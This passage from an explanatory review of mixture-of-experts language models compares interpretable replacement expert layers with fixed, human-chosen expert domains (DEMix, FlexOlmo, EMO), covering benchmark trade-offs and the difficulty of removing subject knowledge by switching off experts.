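Readable experts can also come from an already trained model. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2025) trains replacements for single MLP layers, with up to 86,015 experts in one layer of a 3-billion-parameter model. This many experts fit because they share one output matrix and each expert only rescales the entries of that matrix's output. For example, an expert with scales of 1 and 0.5 turns an output of (2, 4) into (2, 2). In four language models, these layers imitated the originals more accurately than transcoders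 did at the same sparsity, and their experts were about as useful for detecting and steering features. The method avoids much of the usual loss of accuracy, but its experts are closer in scope to single features than to subjects.

### Whether people should choose the domains

Wang, Bhagia and Min object to domains that people choose. They argue that labels for all the training text are hard to obtain, are often ambiguous and build in human biases. They also argue that dividing a model in advance limits its performance and may leave it unsuited to a new domain.

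The evidence that fixed domains hurt performance is weaker than the rest of the objection to them. Fixed domains hurt DEMix on varied sources, but mixing the experts' predictions recovered the loss on average. With four experts and a tuned router, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, compared with 46.3 for a standard mixture of experts trained with the same amount of computation and free access to all the data. The standard mixture reached 51.5 with twice the computation, which let it use all of that data. EMO also lowers performance by about a point. No one has trained EMO and a model with fixed domains on the same text, so it is unclear which approach loses more.

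A more serious problem with fixed domains is that their labels usually describe a text's source rather than its subject. In DEMix, a discussion of cancer drugs on Reddit trains the Reddit expert. Deleting the medical expert removes much of what the model learned from medical papers, but the other seven experts may also have learned some medicine. For a publisher withdrawing its archive, however, the source is the right boundary, and FlexOlmo's guarantee is more useful than any number of tests on groups that formed by themselves.

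Groups of experts that emerge in training do not need labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what each group does. How hard this is depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants a small model for law can choose the experts with a few legal questions, and a bad choice shows up at once as a low score. Removing a dangerous subject is harder, because the engineer has to find every expert that holds some knowledge of it and may not notice a missed one until somebody asks the right question. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could switch off EMO's experts for gambling or biomedical knowledge in some settings, but they have only tested keeping a group, not removing one.
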